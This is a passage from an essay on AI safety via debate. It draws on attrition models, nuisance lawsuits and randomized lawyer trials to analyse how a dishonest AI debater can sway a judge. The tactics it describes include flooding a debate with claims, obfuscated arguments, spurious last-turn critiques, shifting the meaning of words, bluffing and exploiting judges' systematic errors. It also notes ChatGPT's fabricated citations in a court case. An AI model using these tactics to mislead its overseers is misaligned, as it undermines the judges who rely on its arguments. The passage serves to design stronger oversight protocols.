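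With the earlier prize of 10 and cost of 4 per round, a 5% chance of exposing the lie is worth only 0.5 per round, too little to justify continuing against a dishonest debater who won't quit voluntarily. Against such an opponent, the honest debater should continue only if the chance of exposure is at least 40% per round, which is its cost divided by its prize. Above that level, the honest debater would never quit, so the dishonest debater should give up at once. Below it, the honest debater still wins 80% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, because the dishonest debater quits voluntarily less often by exactly the amount that exposure adds.

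The rounds may not be independent either. Suppose that half of all lies have a 10% chance of exposure per round and the other half can't be exposed at all. The average chance of exposure in the first round is still 5%, but 56% of lies survive 20 rounds instead of 36%. Obfuscated arguments are close to the second kind, which no number of rounds would expose.

The judge may also wrongly conclude that the honest debater has lied. If the judge makes this mistake in 2% of rounds and catches a real lie in 5%, a debate that runs until either happens ends correctly only about 71% of the time.

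Information can also change who is willing to continue. In Ramos-Mercado's model of warfare in *Reasons for Peace*, the weaker side concedes at the outset to avoid conflict. If it doesn't, the two sides fight until rare information arrives from the battlefield. One side then concedes immediately, or a new war of attrition begins. Myatt suggests a similar reason why real contests last longer than the theory predicts. A side that looks weaker may keep fighting in the hope of showing that it is stronger than its opponent thought. An honest debater might have the same reason to stay for a few rounds that use a lot of resources.

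### Rivals who bring out the truth

Economists have also built models in which opposing interests help a judge. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts assume that each party can withhold facts but cannot invent them. If the parties' interests conflict, each side wants to reveal the facts the other wants to hide. Even a naive judge can then reach the decision it would have made with all the facts, as long as the parties know those facts and can show them.

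In the pump debate, the honest debater would show the map of the mains, and the dishonest one would point out that the bursts began the month the pump was switched on. Nobody could present a recall of an earlier pump model as a recall of this one.

Dewatripont and Tirole explain in *Advocates* (1999) why it can be better to have two people look for evidence than one. Suppose one investigator is paid according to the final decision and has to search for evidence on both sides. If they find strong evidence on each side, the two may cancel out and lead to the same decision as if they had found nothing, which makes it hard to reward a thorough search. An advocate for one side doesn't have this problem, because any evidence they find for that side improves their chance of a reward.

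Both models reach a more favourable conclusion than the contest models because they make different assumptions about what effort produces. In *Advocates*, effort goes into finding evidence that exists, and in Milgrom and Roberts's model, showing a fact to the judge takes no effort. In the contest models, a side can turn effort into influence whether or not its claims are true. The debates about short stories, where software verified the quotations, are closer to the disclosure models, while a debate full of statistics that the judge cannot look up is closer to the contest models.

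### Who pays in an AI debate?

*War of attrition*, a University of Maryland lecture slide, lists the assumptions of the classic model. The contestants cannot share the prize, displaying costs more the longer it lasts, neither contestant learns anything during the contest, and the one willing to accept the higher cost wins. AI debate usually keeps only the first assumption. Kenton and colleagues dropped that one too, by dividing the reward between the proposer and critic according to the judge's votes.

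The assumption that continuing is costly fails most clearly. Generating text costs the developer money, but a debater rewarded only for the verdict loses no reward by writing another thousand words. If both sides' costs are zero, so are their quitting rates, and the war of attrition predicts only that neither side will concede. Kenton and colleagues' trained critics came close to this, rarely conceding, although their debates had a fixed number of turns.

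Without costs, the effort contest has no equilibrium either, because a little more effort always helps. Debaters would keep writing more until they reached a limit. The growing critiques in Kenton and colleagues' early runs fit this prediction.

The effort formula is more useful, though, when a debate has equal limits. Both sides then use all their space, so the cost ratio becomes a ratio of words. In the pump debate, a refutation takes three times as many words as a claim, so k is 3 even if writing takes no effort. Because the debaters no longer choose how much effort to make, P = t/(t + kᵐ) also holds in the cases where the table has no number. With m at 1.5 and a refutation nine times as long as a claim, the honest debater would win 10% of the time.

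Khan and colleagues' results give rough estimates of t and m for debaters not trained to win. The correct side's 76% win rate between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo makes t about 3.2. If attempts count as effort, Claude 2.1's predicted 61% win rate with four attempts against one makes m about 0.33.

With those values, giving the dishonest side nine times as many attempts would reduce the honest debater's chance of winning from 76% to 61%. The dishonest side would need about 34 times as many attempts to make the contest even. The estimate combines figures for two different models and extends a result for four attempts well beyond the data. It is also based on choosing between drafts, which may affect a judge less than making more claims does. Training could raise m, since a debater learns which kinds of effort influence the judge most, or lower t if the judge has weaknesses that help wrong answers.

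The war-of-attrition model also leaves out the judge, who usually decides when an AI debate ends. Suppose that a judge stops with the same probability after every round and stays for 2.7 rounds on average, as in Michael and colleagues' debates between people. If each round has a 5% chance of exposing a lie, then in 88% of debates the judge will stop before the lie is exposed, however long the honest debater could have continued. With a 40% chance per round, the figure falls to 36%.

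## What do lawsuits show about money and merit?

Litigants pay for every extra hour of argument, and many face an opponent who can afford more hours. In a few courts, officials or researchers have assigned lawyers by lottery or rota. Researchers can use these assignments to separate the effect of having more resources from that of having a stronger case.

### Paying to end a false claim

In American civil courts, a defendant who doesn't respond to a lawsuit normally loses by default, without anyone checking whether the claim is true. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) showed that this rule lets a plaintiff make money from a claim both sides know is nearly worthless.

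Suppose a customer sues the water company for $1,000 over a flooded basement, and both sides know that the basement never flooded. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, filing the claim costs the customer $25, defending against it costs the company $200, and going to trial would cost the customer another $100. The customer has a 1% chance of winning at trial, which is worth $10, so it makes no sense to spend $100 on a trial. If the company defends itself, the customer will drop the case.

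The customer offers to settle for $180. The company can ignore the claim and lose $1,000, defend itself for $200, or pay the $180. Paying is cheapest, and the customer profits by $155. The company would pay even if the customer had no chance of winning, because the customer never intends to go to trial.

The table compares this claim with two better ones from the same paper. Defence costs $200 in each.

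| Chance of winning at trial | Amount at stake | Plaintiff's trial costs | Would the plaintiff go to trial? | Most the defendant would pay to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $100 | No | $200 |
| 70% | $300 | $250 | No | $200 |
| 70% | $1,000 | $250 | Yes | $900 |

A hopeless claim for $1,000 can settle for as much as a good claim for $300. Merit affects the settlement only when the plaintiff would otherwise go to trial.

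A defendant who expects many similar claims is in a better position because it can spread the cost of a common defence across them. If 1,000 people sue a company over the same issue, and it can prepare a common defence for $20,000 and adapt it to each case for $50, each case costs $70 to defend. Anyone whose filing fee and time are worth more than $70 has no reason to sue.

Judges can't easily filter out such claims at the start. Rosenberg and Shavell note that a plaintiff can almost always find an arguable basis for a suit, and a skilled one can draft a complaint that survives an early motion to dismiss. To get rid of the case after that, the defendant has to gather evidence, which is usually expensive.

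Costs can grow further during discovery, when each side can demand documents and information from the other. A request for every email about the new pump takes a minute to write but might take weeks to answer. Rosenberg and Shavell also mention hiring an expert to assert facts that the other side would find hard to refute. They reason that any party able to impose large costs on its opponent can bargain for a better settlement.

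Some plaintiffs sue mainly to impose those costs. A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit against a critic, often for defamation, that is meant to make further criticism too expensive. The plaintiff succeeds if the critic withdraws the statement, or if other critics see the legal bills and keep quiet.

### Costs that come in stages

A plaintiff may also gain leverage because litigants don't pay all their costs at once. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, used this to explain why defendants settle suits that would cost the plaintiff more than they are worth.

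Suppose a trial would win the plaintiff $70 on average and cost each side $100. If the plaintiff had to pay the whole $100 at the start, nobody would believe the threat to sue. Now suppose each side pays $50 before a preliminary hearing and $50 before the trial. After the hearing, the plaintiff can spend another $50 to win an average of $70, so the threat to continue is credible. From that point, a trial would leave the plaintiff $20 better off and the defendant $120 worse off. If they split the difference, they settle for $70.

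The plaintiff can foresee this, so spending the first $50 to get that settlement is worthwhile. The defendant can foresee it too, and may as well pay $70 before the hearing. With ten stages costing $10 each, the same reasoning works for any claim worth more than $10. In a companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk shows that dividing the costs more finely can help the plaintiff and never hurts.

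Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, object that this result depends heavily on Bebchuk's assumption about how the two sides bargain. If the sides take turns making offers, the threat of a trial gets the plaintiff no more than the trial is worth. In the example, the defendant would offer only $20 after the hearing, so the plaintiff would not spend $50 to get there.

Paying lawyers in advance is another way to make a threat credible. Rasmusen gives the example of a plaintiff whose salaried in-house lawyer would otherwise be idle, so continuing the case costs almost nothing extra. An AI debater with words left in its allowance is in the same position.

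How much defendants pay in this way is hard to measure, because a settlement doesn't show whether the claim was good. Bessen and Meurer estimated that patent claims by firms that make no products cost the companies they targeted about $29 billion in 2011, including legal fees and settlements. Critics replied that the companies surveyed were not a random sample. They also pointed out that settlements transfer money between firms, and that some may have paid for the use of valid patents.

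### Repeat players

The richer side may have advantages that money alone doesn't explain. In *Why the ‘Haves’ Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. Someone injured in a car accident is a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player.

Repeat players can anticipate disputes, so they can write contracts and keep records that will help them if one arises. They also have specialists and get to know court staff. Galanter cites a study of debt cases in which the court clerk tended to be more receptive to creditors, who came regularly, than to debtors, who were strangers.

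A repeat player can also take more risks. An accident victim might lose everything on one case, whereas an insurer with thousands of cases cares only about the average result. A repeat player also benefits from a reputation for not giving in, as in the war of attrition, because it will be back in later cases. Galanter notes that one-shotters sometimes have a similar advantage, since they don't have to fear reprisals in the next case and can more convincingly seem irrational.

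Perhaps the most important advantage is that repeat players can choose which cases will set the rules. In one of Galanter's examples, car manufacturers disputed the meaning of a new law with their dealers. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favourable ruling would help in later disputes. It could settle the cases where the facts favoured the dealer and fight the others. The dealers mostly wanted money, so they accepted the settlements, and judges saw a selection of cases that favoured the manufacturers.

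Galanter distinguishes repeat players from the rich. A wealthy person accused of a crime is a one-shotter, while a homeless alcoholic may be in court every month and gain very little from the experience. But most repeat players in America are larger and richer than their opponents, so it is hard to tell whether wealth or repeat play explains their success. Epp, in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, identifies a tension in Galanter's essay between the prediction that parties with more resources will win and the theory that repeat play is the reason.

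Galanter calls the essay speculative, and the win rates available at the time were not enough to test it. In a study of 7,900 civil cases in three cities, businesses and government bodies won more often as plaintiffs than individuals did. In 1992, Songer and Sheehan found a similar ranking in federal appeals courts, where the US government did best and individuals did worst. These results could mean that resources win cases, but they would look the same if businesses and governments sued only when they had strong evidence.

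Galanter gives figures for the US Supreme Court that show how large this selection can be. The government appealed only about a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, barely more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. Its advantage was clearer when its opponents appealed. It won 56% of those cases, compared with about a third for the defending side in general. Better lawyers could explain that advantage, but so could weaker appeals by its opponents.

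### Murder cases in Philadelphia

Assigning lawyers without regard to the case solves the selection problem. In Philadelphia, a clerk sends every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and a judge appoints private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compares the results for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

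Public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs and had investigators. Appointed lawyers received a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial, then up to $400 for each further day in court. In roughly comparable federal cases, the median preparation time was 436 hours. A lawyer who worked that long for $2,000 would earn less than $5 an hour.

Some defendants changed lawyers early on. By the formal arraignment, when researchers recorded each defendant's lawyer, the public defender represented 59% of the defendants first assigned to it and 16% of the others. Life sentences went to 19.5% of the defendants first assigned to the public defender and 26.2% of the rest, a difference of 6.7 points. The first assignment determined the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an estimated reduction of about 15 points for that group.

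After adjusting for age, criminal record and other characteristics, Anderson and Heaton estimated that having a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, or 62%. It lowered the chance of a murder conviction by 11 points, or 19%, and expected time in prison by 2.6 years, or 24%. It made no clear difference to whether defendants were found guilty of any charge, as about 80% of both groups were.

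The evidence on sentences is strong. The result for murder convictions is weaker, because it was only just significant and would not remain so after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Anderson worked for the public defender's organisation for much of the period, though in a different unit.

The researchers then reanalysed the same cases, ignoring how the lawyers had been assigned and comparing defendants by who represented them, with adjustments for the same characteristics. The reduction in life sentences shrank from 16 points to 5, and the effect on murder convictions disappeared. This suggests that the public defender tended to get cases that were harder in ways the court records didn't capture. Ordinary win rates can therefore understate the effect of resources as well as overstate it.

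Clients of the public defenders' office pleaded guilty in 38% of cases, compared with 28% for other defendants, so the office did not get these results by fighting longer. A well-prepared lawyer may be better at recognising when a plea is the best option. Appointed lawyers had little reason to prepare and earned more by going to trial.

### Lawyers for tenants

Researchers have also run lotteries for free lawyers in eviction cases, where resources are often extremely unequal. In the county that includes Memphis, 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants have a lawyer. A lottery matters because tenants who seek help may differ from those who don't. One of the researchers from a trial in Memphis says in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Proof Over Precedent, that even the tenants who sign up first may differ from those who come later.

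*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron et al., 2001) reports an early randomized trial in New York. Courts issued final judgments against 22% of tenants with a lawyer and 51% of those without. The paper describes this difference as independent of the merits, because a lottery gives both groups similar cases on average. The merits may still have influenced individual verdicts.

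Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, found no such effect in a Massachusetts Housing Court. They randomly offered 85 of 184 people facing eviction a lawyer for the whole case. The other 99 could get a lawyer for the day to help them negotiate in the hallway and in mediation. The first group received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time on average and the second 1.7 hours, but the groups did not differ significantly in who kept their home, how much money changed hands or anything else the study measured.

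The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, and it compared a lot of help with a little rather than with none. Everyone had attended a class or met a lawyer before the lottery, and those already in litigation had received help with their court forms. Tenants filed an answer in over 80% of the cases that reached court, so few were likely to lose by default. The first hour or two of help may matter much more than the next ten.

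The court also left lawyers little room to argue. The judge heard almost no case until the parties had met a housing specialist, a court employee who investigated the facts, proposed terms and predicted how the judge would rule. Only seven of the 137 cases that reached court had a hearing with evidence. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* lists this forceful mediation and the quality of the limited legal help among the possible reasons for the result.

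In a companion trial in a nearby District Court, the same researchers found that about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about a third of those offered limited help. The two courts worked differently, but the lawyers also used different methods, so it is uncertain why the trials' results differed. An older experiment in two juvenile courts found a similar pattern. Offering a lawyer reduced the share of children found delinquent from 56% to 40% in one court but made no difference in the other. The researchers attributed the lack of effect to informal procedures that let the judge discourage lawyers from contesting the case.

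In the largest randomized trial of legal help for tenants facing eviction, Caspi and Rafkin (2024, *Legal Assistance for Evictions*) used a lottery to offer lawyers to 307 tenants in Memphis and compared them with 833 others. Having a lawyer reduced the chance of an eviction judgment within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61% (95% confidence interval of about 13 to 32 points).

For the first part of the trial, lawyers could help tenants apply to a public fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed, the effect at 180 days fell to 8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Lawyers still prevented many judgments in the first 30 days, so they could delay evictions even when they couldn't stop them. Caspi and Rafkin conclude that lawyers work well when they can connect tenants with other help. Lawyers seem to have helped more by getting the rent paid than by arguing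 the case.

### What courts do about unequal costs

The most direct remedy for nuisance suits is to make the loser pay both sides' legal costs, as is usual in Britain. The water company could then defend itself against the invented flood and recover its $200, so it would have no reason to settle.

The loser-pays rule also affects honest plaintiffs. When $1,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the plaintiff $100 and the defendant $200, a plaintiff who pays only their own costs will go to trial if their chance of winning is at least 10%. If the loser pays both sides' costs, the plaintiff needs at least a 23% chance. But the rule helps people with small, strong claims. A plaintiff with an 80% chance of winning $120 would not spend $100 on a trial, but would sue if the defendant would probably have to pay the costs.

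From 1980 to 1985, Florida made the losing side in medical malpractice suits pay the winner's legal fees. Hughes and Snyder found that plaintiffs won more often at trial during this period and received larger awards and settlements. This suggests that people with weak claims stopped pursuing them. But some people with good claims may also have given up because they couldn't afford the risk of losing.

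Rosenberg and Shavell do not treat their model as sufficient reason to recommend the loser-pays rule, partly because the rule might increase total litigation. Bebchuk and Chang (1996), in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, show that when plaintiffs can't be sure of the outcome, neither loser-pays nor having each side pay its own fees gives them the right incentive to sue. They consider rules that also depend on how decisively a side won, so that a party who narrowly loses a reasonable case need not pay the winner's fees, as one who brought a hopeless claim would.

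Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants bar settlement. If a defendant did so, no court would enforce a settlement of the case, so a nuisance plaintiff would have nothing to gain by suing. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objects that this would also stop some honest plaintiffs. For example, the plaintiff in the earlier table with a 70% chance of winning $300 would have to spend $250 on a trial for an expected award of $210, so without a settlement this plaintiff would get nothing.

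Many American states allow early dismissal of SLAPPs. In California, a defendant sued over speech on a public issue can ask the judge to strike the claim. Discovery normally stops while the judge decides, and the plaintiff must show that the claim has a reasonable chance of success. If the plaintiff can't, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. This makes SLAPPs much less effective, though the defendant still has to find a lawyer who will wait to be paid.

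Judges can also limit discovery. Rosenberg and Shavell mention changes to the federal rules that let judges restrict requests and penalise lawyers who misuse them. Since 2015, the rules have also required discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, taking into account the amount at stake and each side's resources. But a judge often has to decide whether documents are worth the cost of finding them before anyone knows what they contain.

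Length limits are simpler to enforce. In federal appeals courts, for instance, each side's main brief can usually have up to 13,000 words. The limit protects the judge's time but does little to equalise the parties, because the richer side can spend far longer choosing its words. In an AI debate with a word limit, a side with more compute can gain the same advantage through best-of-N sampling, by generating more candidate arguments and submitting the best one.

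Giving the poorer side a lawyer directly addresses the difference in resources. After Kansas City introduced a right to a lawyer for tenants in 2022, default judgments and eviction judgments became less likely than in neighbouring towns, according to *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (2026). The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the city could have contributed. The legal providers still had too few staff to meet demand.

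A large programme of free lawyers can also impose costs on tenants who never go to court, which a small trial wouldn't reveal. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, studied the gradual introduction of free lawyers across New York City and found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years.

### When AI drafts the filings

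AI lowers the cost of producing legal documents, which could make some nuisance suits worth bringing again. In the example with 1,000 related claims, the company could defend each one for $70. Suing for a settlement makes no sense if writing and filing a claim costs the plaintiff $100, but it does if AI reduces that cost to $50. AI can also make the defence cheaper, so the result depends on which cost falls further.

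Invented citations show how defence could remain more expensive than attack. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers and the judge had to search for cases that didn't exist. The judge fined the plaintiff's lawyers $5,000 and noted that exposing such fabrications wastes the other side's time and money. Fake citations are easy to check once someone looks for them, but a misleading summary of a real decision takes longer to refute because the opponent has to read the decision and explain what the summary gets wrong.

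### How far the comparison with AI debate goes

The twelve claims in the pump debate resemble a nuisance suit. Rosenberg and Shavell say their argument assumes only that the plaintiff will probably win unless the defendant spends more than the plaintiff. The honest debater is in the defendant's position if the judge counts unanswered claims against it, although a debate, unlike a court, doesn't need a rule that a side loses by default when it fails to answer.

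The biggest difference between lawsuits and debate is that lawsuits can be settled. The customer with the invented flood makes money only because the company pays to avoid a defence, and the customer would drop the case rather than go to trial. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no reason to settle, since no deal could leave both better off. A dishonest debater therefore has to take its case to the judge, where being wrong may count against it. This makes the debate equivalent of a nuisance suit less rewarding, though it also takes fewer resources to bring.

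The sides in a lawsuit are also unequal before it starts. A debate between two copies of one AI model removes that inequality. It doesn't remove the effects of repeat play, because both copies can learn the judge's weaknesses in training, much as Galanter's creditors got to know the clerk.

Human judges have more ways to respond than most AI judges do. They can demand evidence, fine a lawyer who lies, and give reasons that a higher court can review. In the Massachusetts Housing Court, where housing specialists on the staff investigated the facts, seven times as many lawyer hours made no measurable difference. That may be because the court checked claims for itself, as the judges did in Elasky and colleagues' more successful debates. But the specialists may instead have pushed everyone towards similar settlements, regardless of who was right.

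None of the lawyer trials can show whether the better-resourced side won when it should have lost, because nobody knew the correct result of each case. Philadelphia's public defenders may have saved innocent people from life sentences, helped guilty people avoid them, or both. Their clients also faced the state, which has far greater resources, so better lawyers may have made the contest more equal and the verdicts more accurate. Debate experiments on questions with known answers could test this directly by randomly giving either the honest or the dishonest debater more time to prepare.

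## Which limits and charges reduce the advantage, and at what cost?

Courts handle unequal litigants with length limits, cost rules and restrictions on discovery. The designer of an AI debate has similar tools, and a few that no court has, such as questioning an earlier copy of a debater. Most of these rules also burden the honest side, because the designer doesn't know in advance which side is honest.

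### Equal limits

A word limit stops a debater from winning just by writing more than its opponent, but it doesn't help against claims that take fewer words to make than to refute. In the pump debate, a claim takes 20 words and a refutation takes 60, so the honest debater can answer only a third of the claims whether the limit is 60 words, 240 or 2,400.

A tighter word limit leaves fewer claims unanswered. With 60 words each, the dishonest debater makes three claims, and two go unanswered rather than eight. If each unanswered claim raises the judge's odds on the wrong answer by 30%, two of them turn even odds into 1.7 to one, rather than eight to one. But the honest debater uses its whole turn on one refutation and never mentions the frost.

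A designer could make the sides equal by limiting the number of claims, as Barnes and colleagues did in the 2019 physics debates. But under their limit of 250 characters, or about 40 words, debaters could rarely define an unfamiliar concept. Both sides therefore wrote ambiguously, and the judge couldn't treat ambiguity as a sign of dishonesty. The researchers let debaters save some space by labeling a piece of text and referring back to it by number.

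Even a soft limit has this drawback. Kenton and colleagues only reduced the critic's reward for excess words, yet they call for less restrictive ways to balance the game.

Limiting the number of turns may have a smaller downside, since a single critique would have been nearly enough in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. But in the tests by Kenton and colleagues, a rebuttal did help a weakened judge against trained critics that bluffed.

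Giving both sides equal compute lets them generate the same number of drafts, but it doesn't help when finding a flaw takes more computation than hiding one. A low limit may also leave an honest critic unable to check a difficult solution.

### Correcting the score for length

A designer can estimate how much length sways the judge and subtract that effect, instead of restricting length. Dubois and colleagues did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They then calculated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

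Telling the reference model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Correcting for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%, removing most of the effect but not all of it.

A correction for length bias has to fit the particular judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges with a fixed piece of harmless padding. The measured bias was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for several much stronger MiniMax models. A correction fitted to the small judge would unfairly penalise long answers if a developer switched to a stronger judge.

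Correcting for length can also penalise an honest debater who needs more words. Suppose a judge favours the honest debater's long refutation by two to one, and the regression attributes a factor of 1.5 in those odds to length. The corrected odds are 1.33 to one, so the honest debater's chance of winning falls from 67% to 57%. That is fair if the extra words were padding, but not if they explained which pump model the recall covers.

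The length correction would have no effect on the original pump debate, because both sides use all 240 words.

### Charging for another round

In recursive debates, someone has to choose which disputed claim the next round will cover. Barnes and Christiano considered letting a randomly chosen debater decide, but found that a dishonest debater could then raise the same question every time it got to choose. Because of this looping problem, the debate can continue indefinitely without reaching a claim the judge can check.

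One remedy is a recursion payment. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, it gives up that part of its score and chooses the next claim. If both would, the protocol picks one of them at random.

Barnes and Christiano don't say how large the payment should be. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and each continuation costs 0.05. Twenty continuations would then cost as much as a win is worth. A debater should usually stop sooner, because continuing makes sense only if it raises the chance of winning by more than it costs. A debater that already has a 50% chance of winning can gain at most 0.5 by continuing, which covers ten payments.

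A charge for each round makes pure repetition unprofitable, but it can also deter a justified objection. Suppose the honest debater has a 40% chance of winning if the debate stops now and a 95% chance if it reaches the false claim. That gain of 0.55 is larger than the total charge for ten rounds but smaller than the total for twelve. If each round splits a claim in two, reaching a flaw takes ten rounds when it is hidden among 1,024 final claims and twelve when it is hidden among 4,096. The honest debater will therefore pursue the flaw in the first case and give up in the second, even if it knows exactly where to look.

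The charge also fails to stop a debater that gains from delay. Suppose a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning now, but would have a 50% chance if it could confuse the judge completely. It should accept the charge for up to seven more rounds to do that. The charge therefore discourages rounds that don't change the verdict, but not rounds that do, even if they lead the judge away from the truth.

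A loser-pays rule, which refunds the winner's payments, would help the honest debater. It would lose the money only 5% of the time, so its expected cost for the twelve rounds would fall from 0.60 to 0.03. But the delaying debater would get its money back half the time, so it could afford 15 rounds instead of seven.

A payment that goes to nobody also stops the debate from being zero-sum. Both debaters are better off if they stop early, so they have the same reason to settle as litigants do.

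### The last word and the spurious critique

In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and condemn it in the final turn. They suggest having both sides write their closing statements at the same time, so that neither can tailor its last speech to the other's. But both debaters can still save their best attack for the end, when nobody can reply. The judge also has to read one statement last, though reversing the order for half of the judges would balance the effect of order.

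A ban on new arguments late in the debate targets this tactic more directly. In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), the debate researcher Ethan Elasky proposes that debaters make every argument in their first speech unless it responds to something new. A critic that began by agreeing with the solution could not then call it wrong at the end. But the rule would stop the honest side from raising a flaw it notices late. It also relies on the judge to recognise new arguments, and the judge in Wells and colleagues' experiment was easy to mislead.

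Wells and colleagues also suggest a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. The right size depends on how often the judge sees through a spurious critique. Suppose one wins 60% of the time, the proposer exposes it 20% of the time, and it fails without penalty the other 20%. If a win is worth 1, the penalty must be more than 3 to make spurious critiques unprofitable.

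With a penalty slightly above 3, a clear and correct objection is still worth making. If it wins 90% of the time and the judge wrongly calls it spurious 5% of the time, the critic gains about 0.75 on average. But a correct objection that is hard to follow might win only 40% of the time and look spurious 15% of the time. The critic would lose slightly on average by raising it, so the critic would stay silent and the wrong solution would survive.

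The proposer has a reason to call every critique spurious. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, proposers already accused the critic in their rebuttals without any special reward for it. Rewarding the critic for conceding that a solution is correct would be gentler, since an honest critic would no longer have to choose between bluffing and losing. Wells and colleagues published their suggestions without testing them, and they say it is unclear whether such fixes lead to a robust protocol or each one will just expose a subtler failure.

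### Letting one claim decide

Under Barnes and colleagues' recursive rules, the last dispute decides the debate, which reduces the advantage of making many claims. A debater can accept an objection as part of its own argument, and only an objection it challenges can become the subject of another round. In the pump debate, refuting the claim about the recall could therefore decide the debate regardless of the other eleven claims.

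This gives a large advantage to a debater that can choose its target, so the researchers tested the rule with the dishonest debater choosing the target. The rule also assumes that a false conclusion rests on a false claim, but all twelve claims about the pump could be true and still mislead.

Barnes and Christiano deal with this by adding to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have claimed. An honest debater that can't fault any single claim can make this question the subject of the next round and explain there why the claims don't support the conclusion. But it has to know why they don't, so the extra question helps little against an obfuscated argument.

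A dishonest debater can also change what its words mean partway through an argument, as in the debates about icebergs. It might argue that the pump raised the pressure in the system and that higher pressure bursts mains. If "the system" means the pipes beside the pump, the first claim is true, but most of the burst mains are on another line. If it means the whole network, the first claim is false.

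Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to switch between the two meanings. The honest debater puts questions of up to 200 characters each to earlier copies of its opponent, which can't adapt their answers to the later rounds. If the answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument they make false. If they contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The judge reads only the answers a debater quotes, so the questioning takes little of the judge's attention.

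An honest debater can also word an answer carelessly, and the rules let its opponent ask a question about ten times and quote whichever answer it likes. If 5% of the honest debater's answers are careless, the opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts. A reader of Barnes and colleagues' post raised a related worry that, under one version of the rule for human teams, a debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest teammates would probably answer differently.

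Training could be unstable too. A debater's copies need to agree but remain unpredictable to an opponent that is itself a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates must make the same move without a private way to coordinate. They think this game has no equilibrium. They found cross-examination promising in several physics debates but don't report how much it improved verdicts. They also worry that it may give dishonest debaters new ways to delay or force a draw.

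### More judges

If one judge makes mistakes, a designer might ask several and take a majority vote. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes with paid jurors on a blockchain, gives the standard formula. If each of N jurors is right with probability p, independently of the others, and N is odd, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (N + 1)/2 to N

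C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from N. Adding jurors makes the verdict more likely to be correct when p is above one half, and more likely to be wrong when p is below one half.

The detective study shows both effects, since accuracy among the judges who explained their verdicts ranged from 72% in one story to 29% in another. If those figures were exact, a jury of nine independent people would be right 92% of the time in the easiest story and 9% in the hardest. The jury would raise average accuracy across all four stories from about 55% to 60%. It could still be worse than a single judge for training, because a debater that discovered what made the hardest story misleading could use it to mislead the jury almost every time.

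Debate researchers worry more about systematic errors of this kind than about random ones. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) describes them as a weak point of debate and discusses ways to reduce the damage. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* cites *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, on both the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries.

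AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit further. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *When the Judge Changes* found correlations of around 0.7 in juries made up of one MiniMax model voting repeatedly. At that level, nine votes are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of extra votes would bring the total to 1.5. For Qwen3 models the correlation was at least 0.94. The eight votes per solution in Kenton and colleagues' experiment likewise reduce random noise in the reward but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

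Mixing different models on a judging panel has limited benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge was more accurate than the whole panel, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge juries from five small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best model alone, and used three times as much computation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) concludes from theory that when judges' errors are positively correlated, adding judges cannot increase the independent evidence without limit.

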